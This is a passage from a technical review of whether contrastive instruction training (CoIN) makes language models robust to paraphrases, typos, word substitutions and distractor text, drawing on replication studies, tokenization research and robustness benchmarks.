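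Yan and colleagues suggest that these tasks benefit most because the contrastive loss groups texts with similar meanings and separates the rest. That is plausible for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but somewhat less so for judging grammar. This explanation accounts for why a model would get better at the task, but not why typos in the instruction would reduce its performance less.

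MRPC, which asks whether two sentences from news stories mean the same, has an outsized effect on the result. With typos in the instruction, the control scored 52.1 per cent on it and CoIN scored 72.4. This 20.3-point gain contributes 2.0 points of the 3.8-point average gain on typos. Over the other nine datasets, CoIN's average gain on typos is about 2.0 points. Training may improve the MRPC score partly by teaching the model to answer in the permitted form. The original Alpaca was right only 15.3 per cent of the time on MRPC when a random string followed the instruction. That is far below what guessing would score on a yes-or-no question, so it probably often failed to give one of the permitted answers.

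MRPC scores also seem to vary considerably between training runs. At λ = 1, the contrastive loss had almost no effect on average accuracy, yet that model scored 63.3 per cent on MRPC with typos, 11 points above the control, and did worse than the control on the other nine datasets combined. The published deviations measure variation across instructions and datasets, but not across repeated training runs.

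Random sampling of test examples also adds some uncertainty. With 300 examples and an accuracy near 70 per cent, the standard error of one score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 300), or 2.6 points. Averaging over ten datasets reduces this to around a point, and the error in the difference between the two models should be smaller still because both answered the same questions. The reductions of 1.9 and 2.5 points for typos and word substitutions are therefore probably more than sampling error, but the 0.4-point increase for paraphrases is small enough to be sampling error alone.

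A spread in accuracy can also miss changes in individual answers. Suppose one wording leads to a right answer on the first of two examples and a wrong one on the second, and another wording does the reverse. Both wordings score 50 per cent, so the spread is zero, although every answer has changed. Sadrieh measured how often this happens by comparing two gaps:

- Overall gap = accuracy of the best wording − accuracy of the worst wording
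- Gap per example = best score minus worst score on each example, averaged over examples
- Hidden share = 1 − overall gap / gap per example

In the example, the overall gap is 0 and the gap per example is 1, so the hidden share is 100 per cent. The hidden share averaged 54 per cent across Sadrieh's models and test datasets. Comparing average accuracies, as Yan and colleagues did, may therefore miss more than half of a model's sensitivity to wording.

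### The picture of hidden representations

To support their explanation, Yan and colleagues paired 300 examples from CoLA, the grammar dataset, with clean and perturbed versions of one instruction, and used UMAP to plot the models' vectors in two dimensions. On the control's plot, instructions with typos and with substituted words form almost separate clusters. On CoIN's plot, clean and damaged instructions overlap much more, especially clean instructions and those with substituted words, though the paraphrases still lie some distance away.

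The overlap matches the accuracy results, since CoIN gained most on the kinds of noise that moved closest to the clean instructions. But the map covers a single instruction from the dataset whose task gained most, and UMAP preserves which points are neighbours better than the distances between them.

The bigger problem is that these vectors come from the end of the answer, where the contrastive loss is applied, and the model has already generated its answer by then.

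Sadrieh measured the newer models' vectors at the end of the answer and at the end of the prompt. The measure is the average cosine similarity between two wordings of the same example, minus the average similarity between different examples, so a higher number means the model groups texts by example more than by wording. The "plain" models were trained on the same set of wordings without the contrastive loss.

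| Model | End of answer, plain | End of answer, CoIN | End of prompt, plain | End of prompt, CoIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

CoIN's effect is very large at the end of the answer. At the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to reply, the effect is slightly negative on the Llama models and slightly positive on the Qwen models. Most of the alignment in the picture probably disappears when the text no longer includes the correct answer.

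Sadrieh also tried applying the loss at the end of the prompt instead, using the two small models. The measure at that position rose to 0.61 on both, but accuracy fell by 0.4 points on the Llama model and by 4.4 on the Qwen model, and the variation between wordings stayed the same or got slightly worse. This counts against the idea that bringing vectors together makes a model robust, at least for rewordings of unfamiliar tasks. It leaves open how CoIN reduced the drop from typos in Alpaca, because Sadrieh's test included neither typos nor tasks from training.

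### Repeating the method on newer models

Alpaca dates from 2023, and later models may have less to gain. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested CoIN on the same four Llama and Qwen models, and Sadrieh's thesis reports a further comparison. In both studies, the control was plain training on the same wordings. The table gives average scores on new tasks, which are best compared within each study.

| Model | Sadrieh and Štefánik, plain | Sadrieh and Štefánik, CoIN | Sadrieh, plain | Sadrieh, CoIN |
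|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.1 | 51.1 | 52.2 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.4 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 54.9 | 52.9 | 54.8 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.3 | 67.3 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

CoIN scored lower in six of the eight comparisons. It scored higher in two, both on the larger models, but the other study found the opposite in each case, so differences of about a point in either direction are weak evidence. In the thesis, CoIN raised the worst wording's score from 30.9 to 38.4 on Llama-3.2-1B but lowered it on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. With CoIN, individual answers varied less between wordings on Qwen3-8B and more on the other three models.

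Sadrieh tested CoIN on new tasks, which are harder than the familiar ones Yan and colleagues used. That can't fully explain CoIN's weaker results, because it again failed to beat plain training on most of the models when Sadrieh used fresh examples from the training tasks. Sadrieh also contrasted each example with only two negatives and kept the original value of λ, and both choices may have suited these models less well. Sadrieh treated λ as an upper limit, consistent with the view that the printed "max" is a misprint.

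Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, are closer to the original in one respect, because they tested typos, word substitutions and distractor text on familiar tasks. But they changed the training data by making each positive example a clean instruction damaged in one of those ways, chosen at random. Their experiment therefore tests CoIN's loss with mixed-noise training. Plain fine-tuning also used the noisy instructions. The scores below are averages over five GLUE datasets. The noisy scores and drops are calculated from the results for four kinds of noise before rounding.

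| Model | Clean, plain (%) | Clean, CoIN loss (%) | Noisy, plain (%) | Noisy, CoIN loss (%) | Drop, plain | Drop, CoIN loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 57.3 | 61.9 | 54.1 | 57.8 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.9 | 82.9 | 76.6 | 81.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.2 | 74.9 | 79.7 | 71.1 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.2 | 82.8 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

The contrastive loss improved the two smaller models' accuracy by four or five points on both clean and noisy instructions. It lowered the accuracy of the two larger models, leaving the 14-billion-parameter model less accurate than the untrained original. The average drop in accuracy from clean to noisy instructions grew for all four models. The results differ most from those of the first experiment on Alpaca. In the first experiment, the contrastive loss reduced the drop caused by typos from 3.6 points to 1.7, whereas Yang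 and colleagues found that it increased the drop from 3.2 points to 7.0, even though their training included typos.

The tests may explain some of this difference. Yang and colleagues applied between four and eight rounds of typos to each instruction, so the damage was heavier. Their plain Alpaca was also a weak baseline, since it scored 41.0 per cent on clean MRPC instructions, down from 62.0 before training. They were also promoting their own method as a rival to CoIN. They kept CoIN's original λ and temperature at every model size, so the poor result at 14 billion parameters could come from settings that no longer suited the model.

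Heavier typos and weak tuning can explain a smaller benefit more easily than a reversal on the same base model. The reversal at least means that CoIN's loss does not reliably reduce the accuracy drop. Two studies used only paraphrases, and the study that tested typos also trained on them. For CoIN, the evidence that paraphrase-only training transfers to other noise still comes from Alpaca alone.

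## Whether robustness to rewording extends to typos and word substitutions

Whether other models would improve on typos and word substitutions as Alpaca did depends partly on how each kind of noise changes the text. Typos create token sequences that fluent paraphrases don't contain. A substituted word looks like ordinary text, and paraphrases often replace words too, but a badly chosen substitute can change the task.

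### What a typo does to the tokens

Most language models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes. The method starts with single bytes, which in English are single characters, and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text into a new token. The tokenizer applies those merges to new text in the same order. Merges don't cross spaces, so a word produces the same tokens wherever it appears. A fluent paraphrase can reorder words or introduce new ones, but each word has its usual spelling and therefore its usual tokens.

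A wrong letter prevents every merge that depends on the right one. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) lists the results for "development", which is normally a single token:

| Change | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | development | development |
| Two letters swapped | develpoment | de, vel, p, oment |
| One letter deleted | develoment | de, vel, oment |
| One letter inserted | develfopment | dev, elf, op, ment |

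The token "elf" may be common in training data, but not as part of a word about growth. Other fragments are rare in any context. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "Asssembly", which can be split into "ass" and "sembly". The tokenizer created "sembly" as a step towards building "assembly", so "sembly" seldom appears as a separate token in training.

A model can get this missing practice without seeing any typos, though not from paraphrases. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) proposes skipping some merges at random, so that the model sees correctly spelt words split in many different ways. Models trained this way handled misspelt input better. The method works by providing the fragments that paraphrases lack.

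### How much the fragments explain

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested whether fragments cause the errors. They put typos in a tenth of the words in questions from four reasoning benchmarks. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 84.5 per cent to 70.6 with neighbouring-key errors and to 56.9 with swapped letters. Filler words such as "um" also made the prompts longer but left accuracy at 84.0. Across 4,160 cases that models had answered correctly on clean text, an increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation roughly doubled the odds of a wrong answer.

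But breaking words into more fragments does not always do more damage. In a smaller test on Llama 3.3 70B, simulated scanning errors broke up more words than swapped letters did, yet the model's mathematics score fell only from 95 per cent to 91, compared with 79 for swapped letters. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the scanning errors produced more familiar fragments. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* similarly found that typos did the most harm of the four changes tested, while putting everything in lower case did no measurable harm. Lower-case text can also change the tokens, but it is common in training data.

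*Broken Tokens?* found that language models are robust to unusual splits of correctly spelled words. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) separates the effect of such splits from that of misspelling by comparing the typo "youneg", which is split into "you" and "neg", with "young" deliberately split into "y" and "oung".

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) traced how this tolerance develops by giving OLMo-2-7B the same programming prompts split into tokens in different ways. During pretraining, the hidden representations of the different versions moved closer together in every layer except the last. Instruction tuning then sharply raised the model's success rate on prompts split in unusual ways, along with its success rate on ordinary ones.

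Paraphrase training could therefore still help with typos. If a model can already reassemble broken words, further tuning on clean text might make it better at using the reassembled words. But both success rates may have risen only because the model became better at programming. Correctly spelt fragments are also easier to reassemble than misspelt ones such as "de, vel, p, oment".

Some of the measured damage comes from typos that change the problem itself, not from their effect on tokens. In the mathematics problems, 77 per cent of previously correct answers became wrong when swapped letters or digits altered a number, compared with 33 per cent when they didn't. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues treat the 77 per cent figure as evidence that the model cannot use the rest of the prompt to recover. But swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which makes a different problem with a different answer, and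 a model that solved it correctly would still be marked wrong.

### When a new word changes the task

Word substitution usually introduces no strange tokens. Rewriting "evaluate the sentiment" as "judge the tone" replaces two words, so paraphrase training should cover good synonyms fairly well. It may cover automatic substitutions less well, because the tools often choose words that are not synonyms.

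Alajrami and colleagues used BERT to replace words in instructions. BERT predicts missing words from the surrounding ones, so its replacements fit the sentence but may change its meaning. For example, a request for a "shorter" version of a "given" paragraph became a request for a "new" version of the "previous" paragraph.

Llama 3.1 70B got the adjective-order question wrong when "following" had replaced "correct". The altered question doesn't specify an order, so it has no right answer. The similar question it answered correctly contained the misspellings "sntnc" and "adjectivee". A reader can recover "sentence" from "sntnc" but can't tell from the word "following" that it replaced "correct".

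Correcting the instruction first is an alternative to training when the original request can still be recovered, and Agrawal and colleagues found it more effective than representation alignment. If the request can't be recovered, a model can give the expected answer only by guessing or by working out the task from the input.

Changes to the task may also explain why CoIN cut Alpaca's performance drop by half for typos but by only two-fifths for word substitutions. If unfamiliar tokens were the only obstacle, paraphrase training should have helped more with the substitutions.

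### Paraphrases and typos on the same questions

*Brittlebench*, which researchers at Meta revised in October 2026, compares paraphrases with typos on the same models and questions. It covers eight models and six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA. The perturbations fall into four groups:

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level | typos, deleted stop words, spaces around punctuation, random runs of spaces, merged words, split words |
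| Padding | quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends of the prompt |
| Augmentation | a persona, an emotional phrase, an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrasing | new vocabulary, new sentence structure, free rewording |

The next table gives accuracy drops in points, averaged over the six benchmarks, for prompts without worked examples. "Worst" means the change in the group that lowered average accuracy most, and a negative number means accuracy rose.

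| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Typos | Deleted stop words | Worst word-level change | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 8.3 | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
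| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 9.4 | −1.8 |

Seven of the eight models lost between 4 and 9 points to typos and no more than 1.2 points to the worst paraphrase. Resampling the benchmarks gives a 95 per cent interval of 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude's worst word-level drop and 0 to 1.5 points for its worst paraphrase drop.

GPT-5 fits the pattern less well. Every change other than typos, deleted stop words and padding lowered its score by between 3.5 and 5.7 points, including spaces around punctuation. Averaged over all the changes in each group, it lost 5.5 points to word-level noise and 5.0 to paraphrases. It seems sensitive to almost any alteration, at least with minimal reasoning.

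The token account may not fully explain the stop-word results. Deleting words such as "the" and "of" leaves every remaining word with its usual tokens, yet it hurt several models nearly as much as typos did. Splitting words creates fragments, but it lowered Claude's score by only 1.9 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by only 2.4. The comparison is rough because splitting affected fewer words than the typos did. The results still suggest that broken grammar matters as well as broken words, and training on fluent paraphrases exposes a model to neither.

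Paraphrases in which GPT-4o changed the vocabulary lowered Claude's score by only 0.1 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by 0.8. These paraphrases are the closest *Brittlebench* comes to testing word substitution, and the results support the idea that models that tolerate rewording also tolerate well-chosen synonyms.

### Whether the questions kept their meaning

The Meta researchers counted meaning as preserved if the correct answer stayed the same and the question kept the information needed to reach it. They focused on typos, merged words, split words and deleted stop words. GPT-5 classified all but five of 2,400 examples (99.8 per cent) as preserving meaning. The failures included a split "greater than" and deletions of words such as "of" that left the relation between two quantities unclear.

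That rate is probably too high. Three experts checked a sample of 35 examples for each benchmark and perturbation, and agreed with GPT-5 on 94 per cent. Since GPT-5 accepted almost everything, most of the disagreements were probably examples that the experts rejected. If 6 per cent of questions became unanswerable, a model with 79 per cent accuracy that guessed among four options on those would lose 0.06 × (0.79 − 0.25), or about three points, even if it were not sensitive to noise. This could explain much of Claude's drop from typos, but not the 7 to 9 points that the other models lost.

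In a separate check, three experts rated the quality of the paraphrases from one to five, and about 98 per cent of the ratings were four or five.

### Changes in individual answers

*Brittlebench* also estimates how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Each answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if not, and the variance of the scores divides into two parts:

- Total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question
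- Brittleness = average variance within a question / total variance

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four versions and another in two of four. Its overall accuracy is 0.75, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. The variance is 0 within the first question and 0.25 within the second, which averages to 0.125. Brittleness is 0.125 / 0.1875, or two-thirds. Most of the open models scored about a half, and the commercial ones above a quarter. These scores combine every kind of perturbation, so they don't show how much paraphrases contribute. They also include some random variation, because the researchers ran each prompt only once.

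On tasks where models write their own answers, noise can also do harm by being copied into the output, even if the model understands the instruction. Word-level changes cut Llama 3.3 70B's score on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, from 47.6 per cent to 1.8 per cent. The models often kept the intended logic but copied damaged names such as "numbe r" into their programs, which then failed to run.

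### Heavy typos and gentle paraphrases

*Brittlebench* shows that a model can tolerate paraphrases and remain vulnerable to typos. The clearest case is Llama 3.1 8B, whose score rose slightly with paraphrases but fell 9.3 points with typos. The size of the gap is less informative because the typos are severe. Each word has a 50 per cent chance of receiving one, so a 20-word question contains about ten misspelt words, whereas each question gets only one paraphrase. Accuracy fell fairly steadily for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B as the number of typos rose, so fewer typos would probably narrow the gap.

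The groups also differ in size. The worst of six word-level changes will tend to look worse than the worst of three paraphrases, even if the changes are equally harmful on average. The size difference can't explain the main result, since typos alone did more damage than the worst paraphrase in every model.

A more serious concern is that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by putting them in standard language. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, provide some evidence for this. They measured perplexity, which indicates how unexpected a model finds a text:

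- Perplexity = exp(average of −log(probability of each token))

Perçin and colleagues used GPT-2 to compare the perplexity of search queries with that of altered versions. GPT-4o's rewordings had lower perplexity than the originals, and typos had higher perplexity. A typo can raise perplexity by splitting a word into unlikely fragments. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4. If a typo turns the last token into two fragments with probabilities of 0.01 each, the perplexity rises to about 17. GPT-4o's formal rewording of "when does the cannes film festival take place" was "When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held?" This version also adds the missing capitals and question mark, so a model's success with it doesn't show that the model would cope with an awkward or unusual rewording.

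The main experiment was on retrieval, in which a search program finds documents for a language model to use in its answer. The table gives the percentage of relevant documents that appeared in the top five results from BGE, a program that compares vectors for queries and documents.

| Dataset | Original query | Formal rewording | Vaguer rewording | Typos in 10% of words | Typos in 25% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
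| HotpotQA | 71.8 | 69.3 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 47.8 |
| Natural Questions | 64.6 | 61.7 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| BioASQ | 36.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 27.8 |

Formal rewording lowered scores by one to three points, and even light typos lowered them by six to fifteen. The vaguer rewordings did almost as much harm as light typos despite their low perplexity, so text that is predictable to a model can still lower its scores. However, these rewordings may also have changed the query's meaning.

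The ranking was different for BM25, an older program that matches exact keywords. On HotpotQA, formal rewording lowered its score from 60.8 to 54.2, and light typos lowered it to 54.3. A new word disrupts this matching as much as a misspelt one. Language models probably behave more like BGE. When given the correct documents, the language models mostly recovered from light typos.

Other ways of making paraphrases give less favourable results. In *PromptRobust*, back-translated prompts did about as much harm as typos. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) notes that researchers usually build paraphrases to be faithful and varied, without looking for the ones that cause mistakes. Results also depend on the prompt format. In *Brittlebench*, every kind of paraphrase raised Llama 3.1 70B's score when the prompt had no worked examples, but with examples the model lost 4.3 points to the worst paraphrase and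 5.9 to typos.

None of these comparisons involves training, but they can show whether the models that handle paraphrases best also tend to handle typos best. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the drop from typos and the drop from the worst paraphrase is about 0.46, which could easily be chance with so few models. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that improving one kind of robustness improves the other, because it might only mean that better models are more robust in general.

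### Reasoning and newer models

Reasoning step by step might help a model work out what a damaged question means. The Meta researchers tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, deleted stop words and extra spaces. Reasoning reduced the average accuracy drop only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Both drops are smaller than those in the main table, partly because this analysis pools individual questions and leaves out responses from which the program could not extract an answer. The noise also slightly lowered the quality of the reasoning, as judged by GPT-5.

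Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, which is newer than any model in *Brittlebench*, on 100 questions from each of their four benchmarks. A tenth of the words contained typos.

| GPT-5.4 setting | Clean accuracy (%) | Neighbouring-key errors (%) | Swapped letters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| High reasoning effort | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

Neighbouring-key errors lowered accuracy by 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 points with it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the problem worse, perhaps because early misreadings spread through later steps. The sample is too small to be sure, since the 5.4-point difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points if the four accuracies are treated as independent. The results do show that light typos still affected a much more recent model, but the tests did not include paraphrases.

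The effect of typos varies by model. *LANTERN* (2026) found that typos lowered Phi-4's score by 9.8 per cent on MUSR, a reasoning benchmark, while two smaller models improved slightly. On a harder version of MMLU, two versions of Gemma-2-2B scored better with typos than without, though such gains mean little if the models were scoring near chance.

### Typos before and after instruction tuning

The multilingual typo study by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to a training experiment, because it compares nine base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning trains a model on many differently worded requests. Alajrami and colleagues note that recent instruction-tuning datasets often include extensive machine paraphrasing and contain very little noise. If training on varied, clean wording made models more robust to typos, the tuned models should have lost less accuracy than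 the base models.

The tuned models generally weren't more robust to typos. They scored higher on clean text, but in many cases typos lowered their scores as much as they lowered the base models' scores, or more. On a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48 per cent to 33 when 40 per cent of the words contained typos. Adding worked examples to the prompt didn't narrow the gap between clean and noisy scores either.

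This is evidence that training on varied wording does not always make models resistant to typos. It is weaker evidence about CoIN, because ordinary instruction tuning lacks CoIN's alignment loss. Models with higher clean scores also have more accuracy to lose. The typos were in the questions and passages, and CoIN does not train models to read those differently.

The losses varied by task and model size. Scores for judging whether one sentence follows from another were fairly robust, and the Qwen models' scores on this task hardly changed when a tenth of the words contained typos. At that noise level, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9 per cent of its average score and the largest 3.7 per cent. The smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7 per cent.

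The comparison between languages suggests that being good at a task is not enough to make a model robust to typos. The table gives the percentage of the clean score lost when a tenth of the words contain typos, averaged over the tasks available in each language.

| Language | Gemma (%) | Qwen (%) | OLMo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| German | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| French | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
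| Greek | −0.2 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Russian | 11.9 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Arabic | 9.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Hindi | 9.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Bengali | 10.6 | 17.5 | 5.9 |

On clean text, Gemma scored slightly higher in Russian than in English, at 57.3 against 56.4. Typos lowered its Russian score by 11.9 per cent but did not lower its English score. If coping with typos followed from understanding the task, Gemma should have been about equally robust in both languages. Zhao and colleagues found an advantage for the Latin script, but Greek is an exception for Gemma, and the mix of tasks differs between languages. Even so, a model's experience with the written forms of a language seems to affect its robustness to typos separately from its ability to do the task, and paraphrases add little to that experience.

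## Whether it extends to distractor text

Distractor text adds material the model should ignore but leaves the instruction intact, whereas typos and word substitutions damage the instruction itself. Distractor text is the hardest case for paraphrase-only training, because pairs of paraphrases teach a model that two wordings describe the same task, but not that part of a prompt can be irrelevant.

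### Equating and ignoring

Write f(I, x) for the model's answer to instruction I and input x, and I + d for the instruction with added text d. Robustness to paraphrases and robustness to distractors are then two different conditions:

- Equating: f(p(I), x) = f(I, x) for every rewording p that keeps the meaning
- Ignoring: f(I + d, x) = f(I, x) for every d that has no bearing on the task

A model can treat paraphrases alike without ignoring irrelevant text, and it can also do the reverse. Suppose a model does a task only if the prompt expresses a single idea, and otherwise replies "unclear". It would treat "Is this review positive?" and "Does the reviewer like the film?" alike, but it would reply "unclear" if someone added "The river froze in January". A program that searches the prompt for the exact words "Is this review positive?", and does the task wherever it finds them, would ignore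 irrelevant text but fail on any rewording.

Training a model to treat paraphrases as equivalent only requires it to give the same answer to texts with the same meaning. An instruction I and the same instruction with distractor text added, I + d, differ in meaning because the second contains an extra statement. Rewording never removes that statement, so no chain of paraphrases connects the two, and the training does not require the model to answer them alike.

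This exposes a gap in the meaning-based argument for paraphrase training, which depends on the model learning to respond to the requested task. Paraphrases share their full meaning as well as their task, so a model could fit the training pairs perfectly by responding to the full meaning, and it would still react to every irrelevant sentence.

The proof doesn't rule out transfer in practice, and CoIN did reduce the accuracy drop from random strings.

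### What hard negatives might teach

CoIN also trains on hard negatives, which keep the instruction but change the input and output. These could make the model rely more on the input, so that distractor text added to the instruction has less effect.

Hard negatives could also do harm. A prompt with a distractor resembles a hard negative because it has the same instruction as the original and different text around it, though a hard negative also has a different output. The contrastive loss pushes hard negatives away from the original, so it might make a model more sensitive to extra text, especially text beside the input. Both effects may be small, because CoIN mainly changes vectors at the end of the answer, after the model has responded to the distractor.

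The choice of negatives, the texts a model is trained to rank low, can strongly affect how well search models follow instructions. In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) studied embedding models, which turn a question into a vector and retrieve the texts with the closest vectors. Instructions had surprisingly little influence. For one of the best models, a string of random keystrokes was among the highest-scoring instructions on a set of science questions. The models also followed instructions poorly when the searchable texts included a paraphrase of each question, which was close in meaning but didn't answer it. Training with such paraphrases as negatives substantially improved how well the models followed instructions.

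The comparison with CoIN is only an analogy, but it suggests that contrastive training teaches the distinctions its examples contain. CoIN's examples don't distinguish relevant text from irrelevant text. To teach that distinction, a developer could add distractors to the positive examples. *Towards Self-Robust LLMs* did this for some of its data, but didn't reduce the average accuracy drop.

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes another way to build such data. It adds one to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data to each example, without changing the correct output. A marked block identifies the instruction to carry out. This teaches the model to follow the marker, which an ordinary user's prompt doesn't contain.

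### Three kinds of distractor

Some distractors take more understanding to ignore than others. The invented examples below could follow the problem "Ali has 3 boxes of 4 pens. How many pens does he have?"

| Distractor | Example | What the model must recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Random string | q7Rw2LxZ0b | The text is not language |
| Fluent but irrelevant sentence | The river froze in January. | The topic has nothing to do with the problem |
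| Irrelevant detail that looks useful | Ali's sister has 5 boxes of pens. | The answer doesn't depend on this quantity |

Yan and colleagues tested only random strings, and the padding in *Brittlebench* is milder still.

Fluent sentences can interfere even when their topic is remote from the prompt's. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) put irrelevant sentences before factual prompts. The sentences were about physics, another country's geography, or a different fact about the same country, and all three kinds lowered the model's score for the right answer. For each prompt, the main experiments used the sentence that lowered that score most, a method that goes back to early work on the subject. Randomly chosen sentences produced the same pattern with smaller drops, so worst-case selection overstates the effect of ordinary irrelevant text.

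Added text can also help. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that random tokens and irrelevant statements slightly lowered the right answer's score in most models. But adding a sentence about the main language of Russia to the prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of" shifted Llama-3.1-8B's top answers from words such as "love" and "football" towards "Spanish". The added sentence contains no information about Argentina, but it shows what kind of answer is wanted. This makes it hard to tell in advance which text has "no bearing on the task", and a model that ignored all added text would lose this benefit.

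### Irrelevant details in mathematics problems

Most research on distractors that look useful uses school mathematics, where it is easy to add an extra number without changing the correct answer. The distractor is usually in the problem rather than the instruction, so these studies test the same skill in a different part of the prompt.

Shi, Chen and colleagues started this line of work with *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023). They added one irrelevant sentence to problems from the GSM8K collection, and accuracy fell substantially. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) notes that it helped to include worked examples with irrelevant sentences and to use self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers. It also describes GSM-Plus, a 2024 benchmark in which added sentences on the problem's topic lowered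 the scores of larger and more advanced models too.

In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) controlled the number of distractors precisely. Their program builds a network of quantities, picks out the chain needed for the answer, and turns other quantities into distractors. It then writes everything in the same style, for example as statements about the number of supermarkets on each campus. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. This is a better measure than the final answer alone, which a guess would get right one time in five because the arithmetic is modulo 5.

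On five-step problems, increasing the number of distractors from 1 to 15 cut Grok-3-Beta's score from 43 per cent to 19 and GPT-4.1's from 26 per cent to 2. Final-answer accuracy fell less. The researchers also report that errors grow roughly as a power of the number of distractors, with Grok's exponent rising from 0.11 for two-step problems to 0.49 for five-step ones. The higher exponent does not fit the scores, because it implies that going from 1 to 15 distractors would multiply Grok's error rate by 15^0.49, or about 3.8, but the rate rose only from 57 per cent to 81.

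*DAGGER* (2026) compares different types of useful-looking detail. Quantities belonging to someone other than the person in the question were the most disruptive, with error rates of 46 to 94 per cent across groups of models, compared with 24 to 81 per cent for irrelevant attributes and 27 to 86 per cent for events that change nothing. These rates include mistakes the models would have made anyway. Models trained to reason at length did better but still lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens.

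### Irrelevant documents and conversations

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested longer distractors on 11 datasets covering document search, reasoning, model behaviour and tool use. They added a random document, a random chat history, or a "hard negative", text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table gives ordinary averages of the dataset scores.

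| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

Hard negatives did the most harm to all four models, but random text also did substantial harm. Lee and colleagues report drops of up to 80 per cent. That figure comes from a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to very low scores. Much of the reported drop comes from one tool-use dataset, where the smallest model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. That model's arithmetic mean fell by 45 per cent.

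The more similar a distractor was to the question, the lower the models' accuracy and the longer their reasoning. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer reasoning, which suggests that the extra reasoning went into judging whether similar text was relevant. These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the losses may differ for the best current systems.

### Training with distractors

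Training can teach a model to ignore distractors like those in its training data. Yang, Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 of their problems, using clean problems, problems with few (light), more (medium) or many (hard) distractors, or a mixture. The table shows the percentage of problems with every step right. The training problems had up to 15 steps, and the longer test problems had 16 to 22. The drops are calculated before rounding.

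| Training | Clean test | Test with distractors | Accuracy drop | Longer problems, clean | Longer problems with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.0 | 35.9 | 46.0 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Light | 67.3 | 64.8 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Medium | 69.4 | 65.8 | 3.6 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
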